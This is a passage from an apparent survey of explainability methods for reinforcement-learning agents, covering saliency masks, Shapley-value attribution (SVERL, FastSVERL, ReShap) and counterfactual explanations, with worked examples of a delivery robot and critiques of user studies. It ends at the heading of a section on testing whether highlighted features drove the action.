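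*VLA-Trace* (2026) examines attention in OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The image patches with the most attention overlapped better with the robot and the object together than with the object alone, so the models were also attending to the arm and gripper. When the instruction was to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, attention moved from the stove to the pot as the task progressed.

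It is reassuring that the attention moved to the pot rather than staying on the wall, but later layers could still discard much of the information about the pot. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to change the pot in the image and see whether the agent's movement changed.

### Learned masks for each action

Instead of building attention into the agent, Zuo and colleagues train a second network to draw maps for an agent that has already finished training. Their method, VisionMask, first appeared in 2024 and produces a separate map for every available action. It works as follows:

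1. Run the agent and record the states it meets and the actions it takes.
2. Feed each state s to the mask network, which outputs a mask mᵢ for each action i, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. Use each mask to make an image that keeps the marked pixels and fills in the rest with a replacement value r: sᵢ = s ⊙ mᵢ + r ⊙ (1 − mᵢ). Make a second image that does the reverse.
4. Run the agent on all of these images with its own weights fixed, and adjust the mask network to reduce a loss.

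The loss has three parts. To write the main one, let a be the action the agent took and let zᵢⱼ be the agent's output for action j, before the softmax, when it receives the image sᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, this part is

−ln [exp zₐₐ / Σⱼ exp zₐⱼ] − ln [exp zₐₐ / Σᵢ exp zᵢₐ].

The first term is small if the agent still prefers action a when it receives only the pixels in a's mask. The second is small if the agent's preference for a is weaker when it receives only the pixels in another action's mask. For example, the robot should go left when it receives only the pixels in the mask for left, but not when it receives only those in the mask for right.

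Another part of the loss is lower when the agent gives all actions nearly equal probabilities on the reversed image, which suggests that the mask has not left out anything useful. The last part keeps the masks small, since without it the network could get a low loss by marking the whole image every time.

An overseer who asks "why not right?" can look at the map for right, but the method concentrates on the action the agent took. Zuo and colleagues allow the masks for other actions to be blank, so the map for right could be empty even if something in the scene favoured that action.

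VisionMask was compared with five other methods in six simulated environments. In Super Mario Bros, the agent took its original action in 95.9% of test states when it received only the pixels that VisionMask kept. With SARFA's maps as masks, the figure was 16.9%. But VisionMask is trained for almost exactly this test, while SARFA scores features one at a time and is not designed to find a set of pixels that is sufficient on its own.

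A deletion test gives a more modest result. It removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks the probability of the original action, so lower scores are better. VisionMask scored 20.4 to SARFA's 55.6 in Super Mario Bros, but the two were nearly tied in the driving game Enduro (32.9 and 33.3) and in a motorway simulator (19.8 and 20.4). Learned masks look like an improvement, but the size of the gain depends on the game and the test.

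The replacement value matters here too. Filling the hidden pixels with each game's background gave the best results when the test restored the important pixels to an empty image. Filling them with black gave a better deletion score, 16.8 instead of 20.4. Zuo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for producing altered images that may not be physically meaningful, but an image that is mostly background has the same problem.

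Newer work uses learned relevance maps for other purposes. *ActGaze* (2026) uses one to guide a robot's movements, with the aim of making them more precise. It trains part of the robot-control model, using altered images, to divide a total relevance of 1 among the patches of all its camera images. Because the scores always add up to 1, they show only each patch's share of the total, so some patches would look important even if the action hardly depended on the images.

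*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) chooses masks by predicting how a person will interpret them. For each candidate mask, it estimates which policy an observer would infer from the state, the action and the mask. It then shows the mask for which the inferred policy is closest to the agent's real policy. An overseer who already knows that the robot never drives into closed doors might see only the person highlighted. This could make displays much less cluttered, but it requires an accurate model of the overseer, and an inaccurate model could hide the feature the overseer most needs to see.

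### Access and cost

The choice of method often depends on what information the designer can get from the agent. If a company sells the robot but does not release its network, gradients are unavailable. If the software reports only the chosen action, most of the other scores are unavailable too.

| Method | What the designer needs | Runs of the agent per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the network's weights | 1 forwards and 1 backwards |
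| SmoothGrad | the network's weights | 20 of each, with 20 noisy copies |
| Blur | outputs for every action, and the value estimate for the value map | 257 for an 80-by-80 frame scored every fifth pixel |
| Object masking | the chosen action's Q-value and a way to find objects | k + 1 for k objects |
| SARFA | Q-values for all legal actions | one per feature, plus 1 |
| Built-in attention | control over the agent's design before training | none beyond the decision itself |
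| VisionMask | the network's weights while the masks train, then only the state and action | none after training |

VisionMask needs little computation per explanation, but it must be trained first. In one comparison, ten rounds of training took about 41 minutes. Zuo and colleagues call the method model-agnostic because it works with any image-based agent and, once trained, needs only the state and action. However, training requires sending gradients back through the agent, which rules out agents like Stockfish. Each mask network is also trained for one agent, so an update to the agent's policy would require retraining.

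Computing time depends on how long each run takes as well as the number of runs. SARFA can remove at most 30 pieces from a chess position, since it leaves the kings in place. It therefore needs no more than 31 evaluations, including one of the original position. But each Stockfish evaluation takes much longer than a run of an Atari network, because Stockfish searches through possible continuations while the network makes a single pass.

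*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) measured how long perturbation methods took to produce a saliency map. Covering patches with a plain colour was fastest, followed by blurring, but both times depended heavily on patch size. At the finest setting, a single map took about 22 seconds with blur and 11 seconds with black patches. RISE, which hides many random parts of the image at once, took about 5 seconds with 3,000 masks.

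A map that takes 22 seconds to compute is fine for studying an agent after the event, but too slow for the traffic operator in Gozlan and Goldman's simulation, who receives a new recommendation every five seconds. That agent observes only 21 numbers, though, so changing them one at a time would take 22 runs of what may be a small network. Computing time is mainly a problem for images, and a designer can reduce it by changing larger patches or whole objects, which makes the explanation coarser.

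### Features that act together or over time

All the robot's scores so far come from changing one reading at a time and looking only at the next action. Either restriction can make us miss a feature that matters.

A feature may affect what happens several steps later. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) accounts for this by letting the robot continue after a change. It divides a successful run into phases at the points where the robot's actions change, such as a shift from reaching to lifting. It then interferes with one or more kinds of input during chosen phases, for example the camera images while the robot reaches, and reruns the policy from the resulting situations. The scores reflect whether the robot still completes the task.

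This method can reveal that an input is essential in one phase and unnecessary in another, which a map of a single moment cannot show. It requires a successful run to start from and many repetitions in which the robot may fail, so it is better suited to testing before deployment than to deciding on the robot's next move.

Features can also be redundant. Suppose the robot had two sensors on the left door, and Q(left) was 2 if either of them registered the door as open. Changing one sensor's reading would have no effect because the other would still register an open door. Both sensors would score zero on object masking, both blur scores and SARFA, and the overseer would conclude that the robot was ignoring the door. Puri and colleagues acknowledge this kind of error as a limitation of scoring each feature independently. Changing both readings at once would show that the sensors matter as a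 pair, but not how much credit each should get, which is the problem Shapley values address.

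## Dividing the credit among features with Shapley values

The two door sensors scored zero because each could substitute for the other. Changing one feature at a time can also give features too much credit. When the robot proposes left with the door open, a person in the corridor and the battery low, closing the door lowers the probability of left by 0.575, and emptying the corridor lowers it by 0.406. These drops add up to 0.981, which is more than the original probability of 0.665. Making both changes together lowers it by only 0.648. The separate drops overlap because left is likely only when the door is open and someone is in the way on the right, so undoing either condition removes much of the same probability.

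Shapley values deal with both problems by testing each feature in combination with every possible set of the others. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together.

### Averaging over every order

In the two-sensor example, we treat a hidden sensor as one that registers a closed door, so Q(left) is −1 when both readings are hidden. Revealing sensor A raises Q(left) to 2, and revealing sensor B afterwards changes nothing, so A gets 3 and B gets 0. In the other order, B gets 3 and A gets 0. Each sensor's average over both orders is 1.5, and the two scores add up to the full rise of 3.

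For the general case, let n be the number of features and let v(C) be the agent's output when only the features in the set C are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the features already known. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. With three features, it is 1/3 when nothing else is known, 1/6 for each single feature known beforehand, and 1/3 when both others are known.

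Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. If all three support a bill, it would still pass if any one of them withdrew, so scoring each party by the effect of removing it would give all three a zero. Their Shapley values are 1/3 each, because the second party to join always creates the majority, and each party joins second in a third of the possible orders.

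For the robot, suppose that it draws its actions from the softmax probabilities, and that its three readings vary independently and take each of their two values half the time. If a reading is unknown, its two values are averaged. The probability of left is then:

| What is known | Probability of left |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.258 |
| a person is in the corridor | 0.378 |
| the door is open | 0.462 |
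| both | 0.665 |

Learning about the person adds 0.120 to the probability if nothing else is known and 0.203 if the door is already known to be open. The person's Shapley value is the average, 0.161. Learning about the door adds 0.204 if nothing else is known and 0.288 if the person is already known about, so the door's value is 0.246. The battery never changes the probability, so its value is 0.

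### The four axioms

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the difference between the output with everything known and the output with nothing known. The robot's scores add up to 0.407, which is 0.665 − 0.258.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the scores for each output.
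- **Symmetry:** two features get the same score if they make the same difference to every set of other features, as the two door sensors do.
- **Nullity:** a feature gets zero if it makes no difference to any set.

Without the last condition, the total could be split equally, which would give 0.136 to each of the robot's readings, including the battery.

Because Shapley values are linear, a display can explain why the robot prefers left to right by computing scores for Q(left) and Q(right) and subtracting the second set from the first. For this robot, replacing one reading at a time gives the same result, because the door and the person affect the gap between the two Q-values separately, leaving no shared effect to divide. Computing Shapley values is worth the extra work only when features interact.

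Although the axioms ensure that credit is divided consistently, Shapley values may not show the overseer how the features interact. If two door sensors together raise Q(left) from −1 to 2, each gets a score of 1.5 whether either sensor alone is enough for the full increase, both are needed, or each adds 1.5 on its own. If one sensor then failed and registered a closed door, Q(left) would be 2 in the first case, −1 in the second and 0.5 in the third. An overseer who saw only the two scores could not tell which case applied.

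### Behaviour, return and prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) argue in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that researchers had been applying Shapley values to agents without working out what the scores meant. Some had explained the policy and others the value function, often with the SHAP software, as if either explanation would account for the agent's performance. The paper's framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), separates three things to explain: the agent's behaviour, the return it actually gets, and its prediction of that return. The Shapley formula is the same for all three, but v(C) is different for each.

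For behaviour, v(C) is the expected probability of the action when only some features are known:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′).

Here s_C stands for the values of the known features, and p(s′ | s_C) is how often the agent, following its own policy, is in state s′ out of all the times it is in a state that matches those values. The robot's table above is an example. The formula uses probabilities because actions such as "left" and "wait" have no meaningful average.

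When explaining the return, v(C) is the return the agent would expect if it knew only the features in C when choosing its action in the state being explained. It makes that choice with the averaged probabilities from the behaviour formula and follows its normal policy in every other state. In the example, the door is open and a person is on the right. If the robot knew none of its readings, it would go left with probability 0.258 and right with probability 0.638. Its expected return would be 2 × 0.258 + 1 × 0.638 = 1.154, compared with 1.575 when it knows all of them.

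For the prediction, v(C) is simply the average of the agent's value estimates over the matching states. The agent's choices don't change. Assuming that the robot's Q-values are accurate, the three sets of scores are:

| Target | Door | Person | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of left) | 0.246 | 0.161 | 0 |
| Return | 0.305 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Prediction of the return | 0.355 | −0.675 | −1.5 |

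The person has a positive score for behaviour because their presence makes the robot more likely to choose left. The score for return is also positive, since a robot that knows about the person is less likely to choose the worse route. But the score for prediction is negative, because the robot expects less reward when it meets a person than when the corridor is empty.

Beechey and colleagues use two small games to show how far the targets can differ. In a grid where the best move is always north, the agent's row has a prediction score of −0.5 in one square, because the row indicates how far away the goal is. Knowing the row changes neither the agent's move nor its return. In noughts and crosses, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is always zero. Every square therefore gets a prediction score of zero, including the two that hold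 the opposing marks it must block. Without knowing about those marks, the agent could fail to block and lose.

A feature's effect on behaviour can also differ from its effect on return, as with the road sign whose direction decided the turn but not the length of the trip. The return scores are useful for deciding whether to keep a sensor, because they measure how much return the robot would lose without it.

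### When two readings go together

So far the battery level has varied independently of everything else. Now suppose it is always low when a person is in the corridor and always full when the corridor is empty, perhaps because the robot works hardest when the building is busy. The policy is unchanged and still ignores the battery.

The SVERL behaviour formula still gives the battery credit. Someone who knows only that the battery is low can infer that a person is there, so the expected probability of left rises from 0.258 to 0.378, just as it would if they knew only about the person. Once they know either fact, learning the other doesn't change the probability. The battery and the person each get 0.074, and the door gets 0.260.

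This is consistent with the nullity axiom, which applies to the function v(C), not to the agent's network. Knowing the battery reading changes v(C), even though changing the reading would not change what the robot does.

Alternatively, the software can fill in the unknown readings independently of the known ones. To find the probability of left when only the door and the person are known, it would keep those two readings and take the battery reading from any past state, including one with an empty corridor. The battery then gets 0 again, the person 0.161 and the door 0.246. Researchers call this off-manifold filling because it can create states that never occur. The SVERL formula is on-manifold because it draws the unknown readings from their joint distribution with the known ones, and so keeps to states that the agent visits.

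Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that independent filling is simple but can break physical constraints, for example by producing a combination of joint positions that a robot arm could never reach. They add that filling from the joint distribution avoids this but requires knowing how every group of features depends on every other, which is hard to model when there are many features and takes a lot of computation to estimate while the agent is running.

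There is also a disagreement about what the scores should mean. The best argument for using the joint distribution is that a network's outputs in impossible states may be arbitrary. Suppose the robot's network gave "left" a probability of zero whenever its input combined a person in the corridor with a full battery, or an empty corridor with a low battery. The robot never meets these combinations, so its behaviour would not change. But with independent filling, the battery's score would rise from 0 to 0.098, showing the overseer an effect that comes from situations that cannot happen, while the SVERL scores would stay the same.

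There is also a strong argument for independent filling, and it matters more for safety. A second robot might have learned to use the battery reading instead of the person reading, so that it avoids the right corridor whenever its battery is low, whether or not anyone is there. The two robots behave identically in every state they have met, so the SVERL formula gives them identical scores. Independent filling gives 0.161 to the person reading for the original robot and 0.161 to the battery reading for the second. An overseer needs to know the difference, because if someone fitted a larger battery, the second robot would start driving towards people.

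For a robot with a few readings, independent filling seems the better default, since the purpose is to show what the agent's network depends on. It is less convincing for images, because mixing parts of different frames can produce scenes unlike any the agent trained on. The display should show which rule it uses, since the battery's contribution can correctly be 0.074 under one rule and zero under another.

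Designers can sometimes avoid the dispute by treating readings that always go together as one feature. If the person and the battery are combined, they get 0.161 together and the door gets 0.246 under either rule. The overseer does not learn which of the two readings the robot used, but also does not see an invented division of credit between them. Similar questions arise when a language-model agent finds the same fact in two places in its text.

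### The cost of exact scores

The exact formula requires v(C) for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The robot's three readings have only 8, but the 21 numbers in Gozlan and Goldman's traffic simulation have about 2.1 million, and 30 removable chess pieces would have more than a billion. Each v(C) is also an average over many states, which multiplies the computation.

The usual remedy is to sample. To estimate the score of the robot's person reading, the software does the following:

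1. Put the features in a random order and treat those that come before the person reading as known.
2. Pick a random past state to supply the values of the unknown features.
3. Run the agent twice, once with the person reading from the current state and once with the one from the past state, keeping everything else the same.
4. Record the difference in the output, repeat many times and take the average.

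As Beechey and colleagues explain, this average approaches the exact Shapley value under independent filling, and it is one of the approximations in SHAP. With 100 samples for each of the 21 traffic readings, it would take 4,200 runs of the agent instead of millions. But the result would be noisy, and halving a typical error takes about four times as many samples. Sampling from the joint distribution instead requires past states that match the known features, and with many features there may be few or no matches.

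### Training a network to produce the scores

Sampling must be repeated for every new state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) proposes FastSVERL, which trains separate networks to learn the scores for all states in advance. It needs two networks to explain the agent's behaviour.

One network estimates v(C). It receives a state in which a special value hides some of the features, and it is trained to predict the probability that the agent gives to an action in the full state. Many states look the same once those features are hidden, so the prediction that minimises the squared error is the average probability over those states. This average is the SVERL behaviour function.

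The other network outputs a score φᵢ for every feature. Training adjusts the network so that the scores of the features in each randomly chosen set C add up as closely as possible to v(C) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the output with no features known. Among scores that add up to the right total, the Shapley values have the smallest squared error, provided that the sets are weighted correctly. A trained network's scores usually miss this total slightly, so FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the features.

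This correction can give credit to a feature that the agent ignores. If the robot's three scores summed to 0.377 instead of 0.407, the correction would add 0.01 to each, including the battery's. An approximate score close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a feature had an effect.

Explaining the return requires another network, because the agent might end up in different states if it acted knowing only some of the features. This network estimates the return for each combination of a state and a set of known features. It can learn from new experience or from the experience the agent collected during training. Reusing experience was faster in the tests, but works only if the old data cover the relevant states.

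Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The smallest has 8 features and 53 states, so they could compute the exact Shapley values for comparison. The average squared error fell below 0.01 for each kind of network used to explain the return, although errors in one network made the next one less accurate. A squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1, which would be too large to separate 0.074 from zero, but the actual errors may have been well below this limit.

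They also trained the behaviour networks on much larger versions:

| Features | States, at least | Updates for the v(C) network | Updates for the score network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The amount of training hardly grew with the size of the game, which is encouraging because 36 features form nearly 69 billion sets. However, exact scores could not be computed for these games, so the experiment shows that training converged but not that the scores were correct. A low training error for the score network means that it matches the v(C) network, which could itself be wrong. In one position of the largest game, the scores highlighted the three most recent guesses and gave almost no credit to the empty rows, which is stronger evidence that the scores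 are plausible than that they are faithful.

A simpler variant leaves out the v(C) network and uses the agent's action probability in a single randomly drawn state that matches the known features. Each probability is a poor estimate of v(C), but the errors average out over training. In the smallest Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values of v(C).

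The researchers measured speed in training updates and did not record computing times. After training, the score network needs only one pass per state, which should be fast enough for an overseer with a few seconds to decide. In another test, Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent so that the scores would keep up with its changing policy. The errors rose sharply as the agent improved when there were only one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with ten or fifty.

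### ReShap and its user study

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, combine Shapley scores with a simpler copy of the agent. They trained agents on the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner and on LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft. They recorded each agent's states and actions over 1,000 episodes. For the Atari games, they used a neural network to condense the images into 16 numbers, which served as the features. They computed SHAP scores for the features, then fitted a decision tree and two kinds of regression to predict the agent's action from the same features.

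The SHAP scores describe the original agent and play no part in building the tree, which is a separate model that imitates the agent. In both Atari games, the trees earned about the same return as two of the three agents they copied (the third took the same action every time, so matching it was trivial). LunarLander was harder. For one agent, the tree chose the same action in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return, while logistic regression agreed in 73% of states and earned almost twice the agent's return. In about a fifth of states, an overseer who relied on that tree would see reasons for an action the agent didn't choose.

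The features in LunarLander are easy to understand. One of them, falling speed, had the largest average SHAP score for all three agents. The features in Ms. Pac-Man have numbers instead of names. For example, one path through the tree leads to action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. Qian and colleagues used a language model to turn such paths into sentences, but the sentences still referred to the features by number. They acknowledge the features' lack of meaning as a limitation.

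Their user study had 50 participants and used only Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant saw the decision tree and feature values from four game states, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers measured how long the answers took and whether they matched the tree's output, then asked participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Participants saw a decision tree rather than raw attributions, so the study cannot show whether Shapley scores help people. A correct answer also doesn't show that a participant could predict the agent, because it only had to match the tree's choice.

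The paper concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but this is hard to assess. It presents the answers, times and ratings in charts without giving averages in the text. The questions also do not seem to fit the tree. They list values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, but none includes feature 13, which the tree tests first.

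## Showing what would have changed the action

A counterfactual state is similar to the current state, but in it the agent would act differently. It shows the overseer directly how a feature affects the action, whereas attribution scores leave the overseer to work this out. When the delivery robot proposes going left, for example, the display might read "If the corridor were empty, the robot would go right."

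### The smallest change that flips the action

For an agent that takes action a in state s, the search is:

minimise d(s, s′), subject to the agent taking a′ in state s′, where a′ ≠ a.

Here d measures how far apart two states are. The overseer can name the alternative action a′ or accept any action other than a. For the robot, let d be the number of readings that change. The table starts from the state with the door open, a person in the corridor and the battery low. It also includes the more cautious robot from earlier, whose Q(right) is −5 when someone is in the corridor.

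| Change | Original robot | Cautious robot |
|---|---|---|
| none | left | left |
| close the door | right | wait |
| empty the corridor | right | right |
| fill the battery | left | left |

The changed state should be realistic as well as close to the original, meaning that it resembles states the agent really meets. Some changes to an image flip a network's output although people can't see them, and an overseer would learn nothing from two pictures that look identical. If the overseer wants to act on the explanation, the changed state should also be possible. If the building manager had taken the left door off its hinges, a closed left door would be realistic but no longer possible.

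Requiring realistic states has the same drawback here as it does for Shapley values. If the battery were always low when someone was in the corridor and full otherwise, a search limited to familiar states would have to change both readings together and couldn't show which one the robot used.

### Which answer to show

The original robot has two equally small counterfactuals. An overseer who sees only that the robot would go right if the corridor were empty may wrongly conclude that it keeps out of occupied corridors. The other counterfactual shows that the robot would also go right if the door closed while the person was still there. Whoever chooses which one to display influences how the overseer understands the agent, even though both are true.

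With three readings, the display can list every single change that flips the action. It should also report when no change would produce the action an overseer asks about. If the overseer asks "why not wait?", for example, the display should show that no combination of readings makes the original robot wait, because Q(right) is always higher than Q(wait).

Always choosing the smallest change has its own bias. The robot has two door sensors, either of which is enough, so closing the door to change its action would mean changing both readings. The search would therefore return only the corridor and leave the door out of the display, even though the door matters as much as before. A search that also considered larger changes would find the pair of sensors.

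Counterfactuals are easier to check than scores. The software can run the agent on the changed state to test whether the action flips, whereas no single run can confirm a Shapley value of 0.161. But a counterfactual doesn't show how much each feature matters. Closing the door lowers Q(left) − Q(right) by 3 and emptying the corridor lowers it by 2, yet both appear only as changes that send the robot right. A feature that influences the Q-values without flipping the action doesn't appear.

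### Generating a changed game image

Images have far too many possible changes to list, so researchers train networks to draw counterfactual states. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, did this for agents that play Atari games. They imagined a person testing an agent before accepting it, who would pause a replay and ask for a counterfactual. Their method works as follows:

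1. Let the trained agent play for 25 million steps, with some random actions, and record each image and the agent's action probabilities. Also record z, the 256 numbers in the layer of its network just before the output.
2. Train an encoder to compress each image into 16 numbers, and a generator to redraw the image from those numbers and the action probabilities.
3. Train a third network to guess the action probabilities from the 16 numbers alone, and train the encoder to defeat it. The 16 numbers then carry little information about the choice, so the generator has to rely on the probabilities to draw whatever goes with it.
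4. Train another pair of networks to translate z into a more compact code and back. Points near each other in this code should stand for similar and plausible internal states of the agent.
5. To explain an image, start at its point w₀ in the compact code and search for the point w that minimises ‖w − w₀‖² + ln(1 − p(w)), where p(w) is the probability of the alternative action.
6. Turn w into action probabilities and give them to the generator, along with the image's original 16 numbers.

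The first term in step 5 keeps the search near the starting point, and the second pulls it towards states where the alternative action is likely. "Smallest" is therefore measured in the agent's internal representation rather than in the picture. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots in the original image, but would move right if one enemy were removed.

These steps never run the agent on the finished image. The search finds an internal state that favours the other action, and the generator then draws a picture to match, but the agent might not enter that state when given the picture. An overseer's display should include a check that runs the agent on the image. Because the agent needs four consecutive frames and the generator draws only one, the designers would have to decide whether an enemy deleted from the latest frame should also be deleted from the three before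 it.

An image could pass the check and still be a poor explanation. Olson and colleagues point out that an agent may strongly favour the alternative action in a visibly fake picture. In the submarine game Seaquest, one of their counterfactuals contained two of the player's submarines, although the training images never did. Small objects such as shots also sometimes disappeared. If a display removed an alien and a bullet together, a reader who noticed only the alien would misunderstand why the action changed.

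The amount of change also depends on how strongly the encoder is trained to leave out information about the action, which is a setting the designers choose. Low values produced almost invisible changes, and high values distorted the picture. So an overseer can't treat the amount of change on the screen as a measure of how close the agent was to acting differently.

### Whether people could find the flawed agent

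Olson and colleagues first tested whether the images looked real. Thirty people without machine-learning expertise rated 30 Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual states 4.00 and images from a simplified version of the method 1.93. They report no statistically significant difference between the real frames and the counterfactual states. This is weak evidence that people couldn't tell those two apart, because the gap was nearly a full point and there were so few raters.

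The second study set a more useful task: 60 participants had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The researchers had trained one agent with the part of the screen showing the player's ship hidden, until it scored about as well as the normal one. Participants watched a video of each agent and gave a first answer. They then examined ten displays per agent, each with the original image, the changed image and highlights marking the difference, and ticked the objects they thought the agent attended to. After seeing a tally of their own ticks, they answered again.

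Half of the participants saw generated counterfactual states. For the others, the software searched 25 million recorded frames for the closest one, as measured by z, in which the agent had acted differently.

| Display | Identified the flawed agent from the videos | Identified it after the displays | Also diagnosed the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 60% |
| Nearest recorded frames | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17% |

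Nobody in either group had diagnosed the flaw from the videos, and guessing would give 12.5%. The paper's counts contradict a passage in it that says the recorded frames also helped people identify the flawed agent. These frames were realistic but often very different from the original. Some came from after the game had reset or showed many more enemies, so participants saw many highlights with no obvious meaning. For this task, closeness to the original state seems to have mattered more than realism.

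The result is encouraging, but the researchers used a stronger setting for the flawed agent so that its counterfactuals would show visible changes. The two agents' pictures therefore differed partly because of the setting. Participants also saw ten displays per agent. The flawed agent's ship never moved in its counterfactuals, which is informative over ten pictures but would be easy to miss in one. The study therefore supports using counterfactuals to test an agent before deployment more than using them to judge a single proposal.

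The selection of displays probably affected the result too. The software picked moments at least ten steps apart, using a measure of how evenly the agent's probabilities were spread over its actions. For each moment, it found a nearby counterfactual for every alternative action, then showed the one that had moved furthest in the compact code, leaving out the action of doing nothing. The researchers chose the furthest one because many alternatives produced no visible change. This makes the pictures clearer, but an overseer who wants to know how easily the proposal could have been different would need the nearest alternative. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing displays for participants, rather than letting them explore, may have limited what the participants learned.

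### GANterfactual-RL

Unlike the method above, GANterfactual-RL, which Huber, Demmler and colleagues published in 2023, does not need access to the agent's internal layers. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a model-agnostic method based on StarGAN, which translates images between labelled groups, such as photographs of people with different hair colours. GANterfactual-RL groups images by the action the agent chose in response to them.

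A StarGAN generator receives an image and the label of a target group, and redraws the image to fit that group. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real images from generated ones and to recognise which group an image belongs to. The generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real and assigns to the target group. It is also trained to turn the new image back into something close to the original, which stops it from drawing an unrelated scene. If the robot chose its actions based on camera images, the generator could redraw an image labelled "left" as one labelled "right", perhaps by erasing the person.

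This design works with any agent whose images and actions the designers can record. However, the generator learns what usually accompanies an action, which may differ from what causes it. If the battery gauge were visible and always full when the corridor was empty, the generator would probably fill the gauge as well as erase the person. The picture would be realistic and the robot would go right, so running the robot on it would not expose the error. Someone would have to undo each change separately and run the robot again to find out that the gauge was irrelevant.

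### "Why not that other action?"

An overseer who expected a different action may care more about what that action would lead to in the current state than about what the agent would do in a different state. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that goes down around a wall even though going up looks shorter. The upper route passes stairs, and the agent lost reward near stairs during training, but its Q-values don't show this.

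To recover the reason, they train extra networks called influence predictors alongside the agent, one for each source of reward. The predictor for source c learns

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, b),

where r_c is the reward from that source alone, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions b available there. The absolute value makes penalties count as positive, so U_c measures how strongly a source is felt in a state, whether it is good or bad. The predictors learn from the agent's experience but never affect its actions.

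When someone proposes another action, the software simulates both routes and averages each predictor's output along each one. It then uses the differences to fill in a sentence template, giving, for example, "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." Here "fear" only means that the stairs predictor has a higher average on the route going up.

That average also differs from the agent's estimate of its risk, because the formula takes a maximum over actions and so gives the penalty an agent could collect if it headed for the stairs. A robot that could pass the top step without risk of falling would still get a high score there. Reward decomposition avoids this problem when it estimates each kind of reward under the agent's actual policy.

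In a small grid world, the researchers checked the predictors by adding the positive influences for each action and subtracting the negative ones. The action with the highest total matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. Agreement rose to 83% in states where at least one influence exceeded 0.1, and to over 90% at higher thresholds. The sentences are therefore most trustworthy close to a reward or a hazard. A second experiment used 15 predictors in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Over nine runs of one agent on one map, the predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own estimates by about 3% on average, though close values don't guarantee the same choice of action.

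They also asked 81 people to predict whether the grid-world agent would go up or down. Some coloured shapes carried a penalty, and participants had to learn which. The software rigged the first round so that everyone's guess was wrong, then gave an explanation, and two more rounds followed. The percentages in the paper correspond to these counts:

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
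| Experiential | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 |
| Heat map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The experiential sentences also named the dangerous objects, which people had to infer from the Q-values and heat map. A plain statement that blue squares carried a penalty might have worked just as well, without any comparison of routes.

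Comparing simulated routes can also mislead the overseer. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that two simulated futures can both look plausible even though hidden background factors differ between them. If the robot's simulator happened to add a crowd on the right route but not on the left, the explanation would wrongly attribute the crowd to the turn.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, start from the user's preferred action and work back to a state. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the present state and an action. They train a second network on the same experience in reverse, so that it predicts the earlier state from the later one. The display shows the user this earlier state as how the world should have looked for the agent to do what the user wanted.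 Users can't retrain the agent, but they may be able to change the state it acts on, for example by moving an object.

Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people, who had to work out why an agent in a modified Crafter world was failing to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw generated images of what the agent expected. The researchers report that these images significantly improved understanding.

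The task suited the method unusually well. The researchers had deliberately overfitted the agent to a fixed layout, so its expected state closely resembled the world before anyone interfered, and participants could find the cause by comparing two images. The other 33 participants saw no explanation, so the study doesn't show whether a saliency map would have helped as much. The reverse model also produces a likely earlier state rather than the smallest change that would have altered the action, so the image may include differences that had no effect on the agent's choice.

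## Testing whether the highlighted features really drove the action

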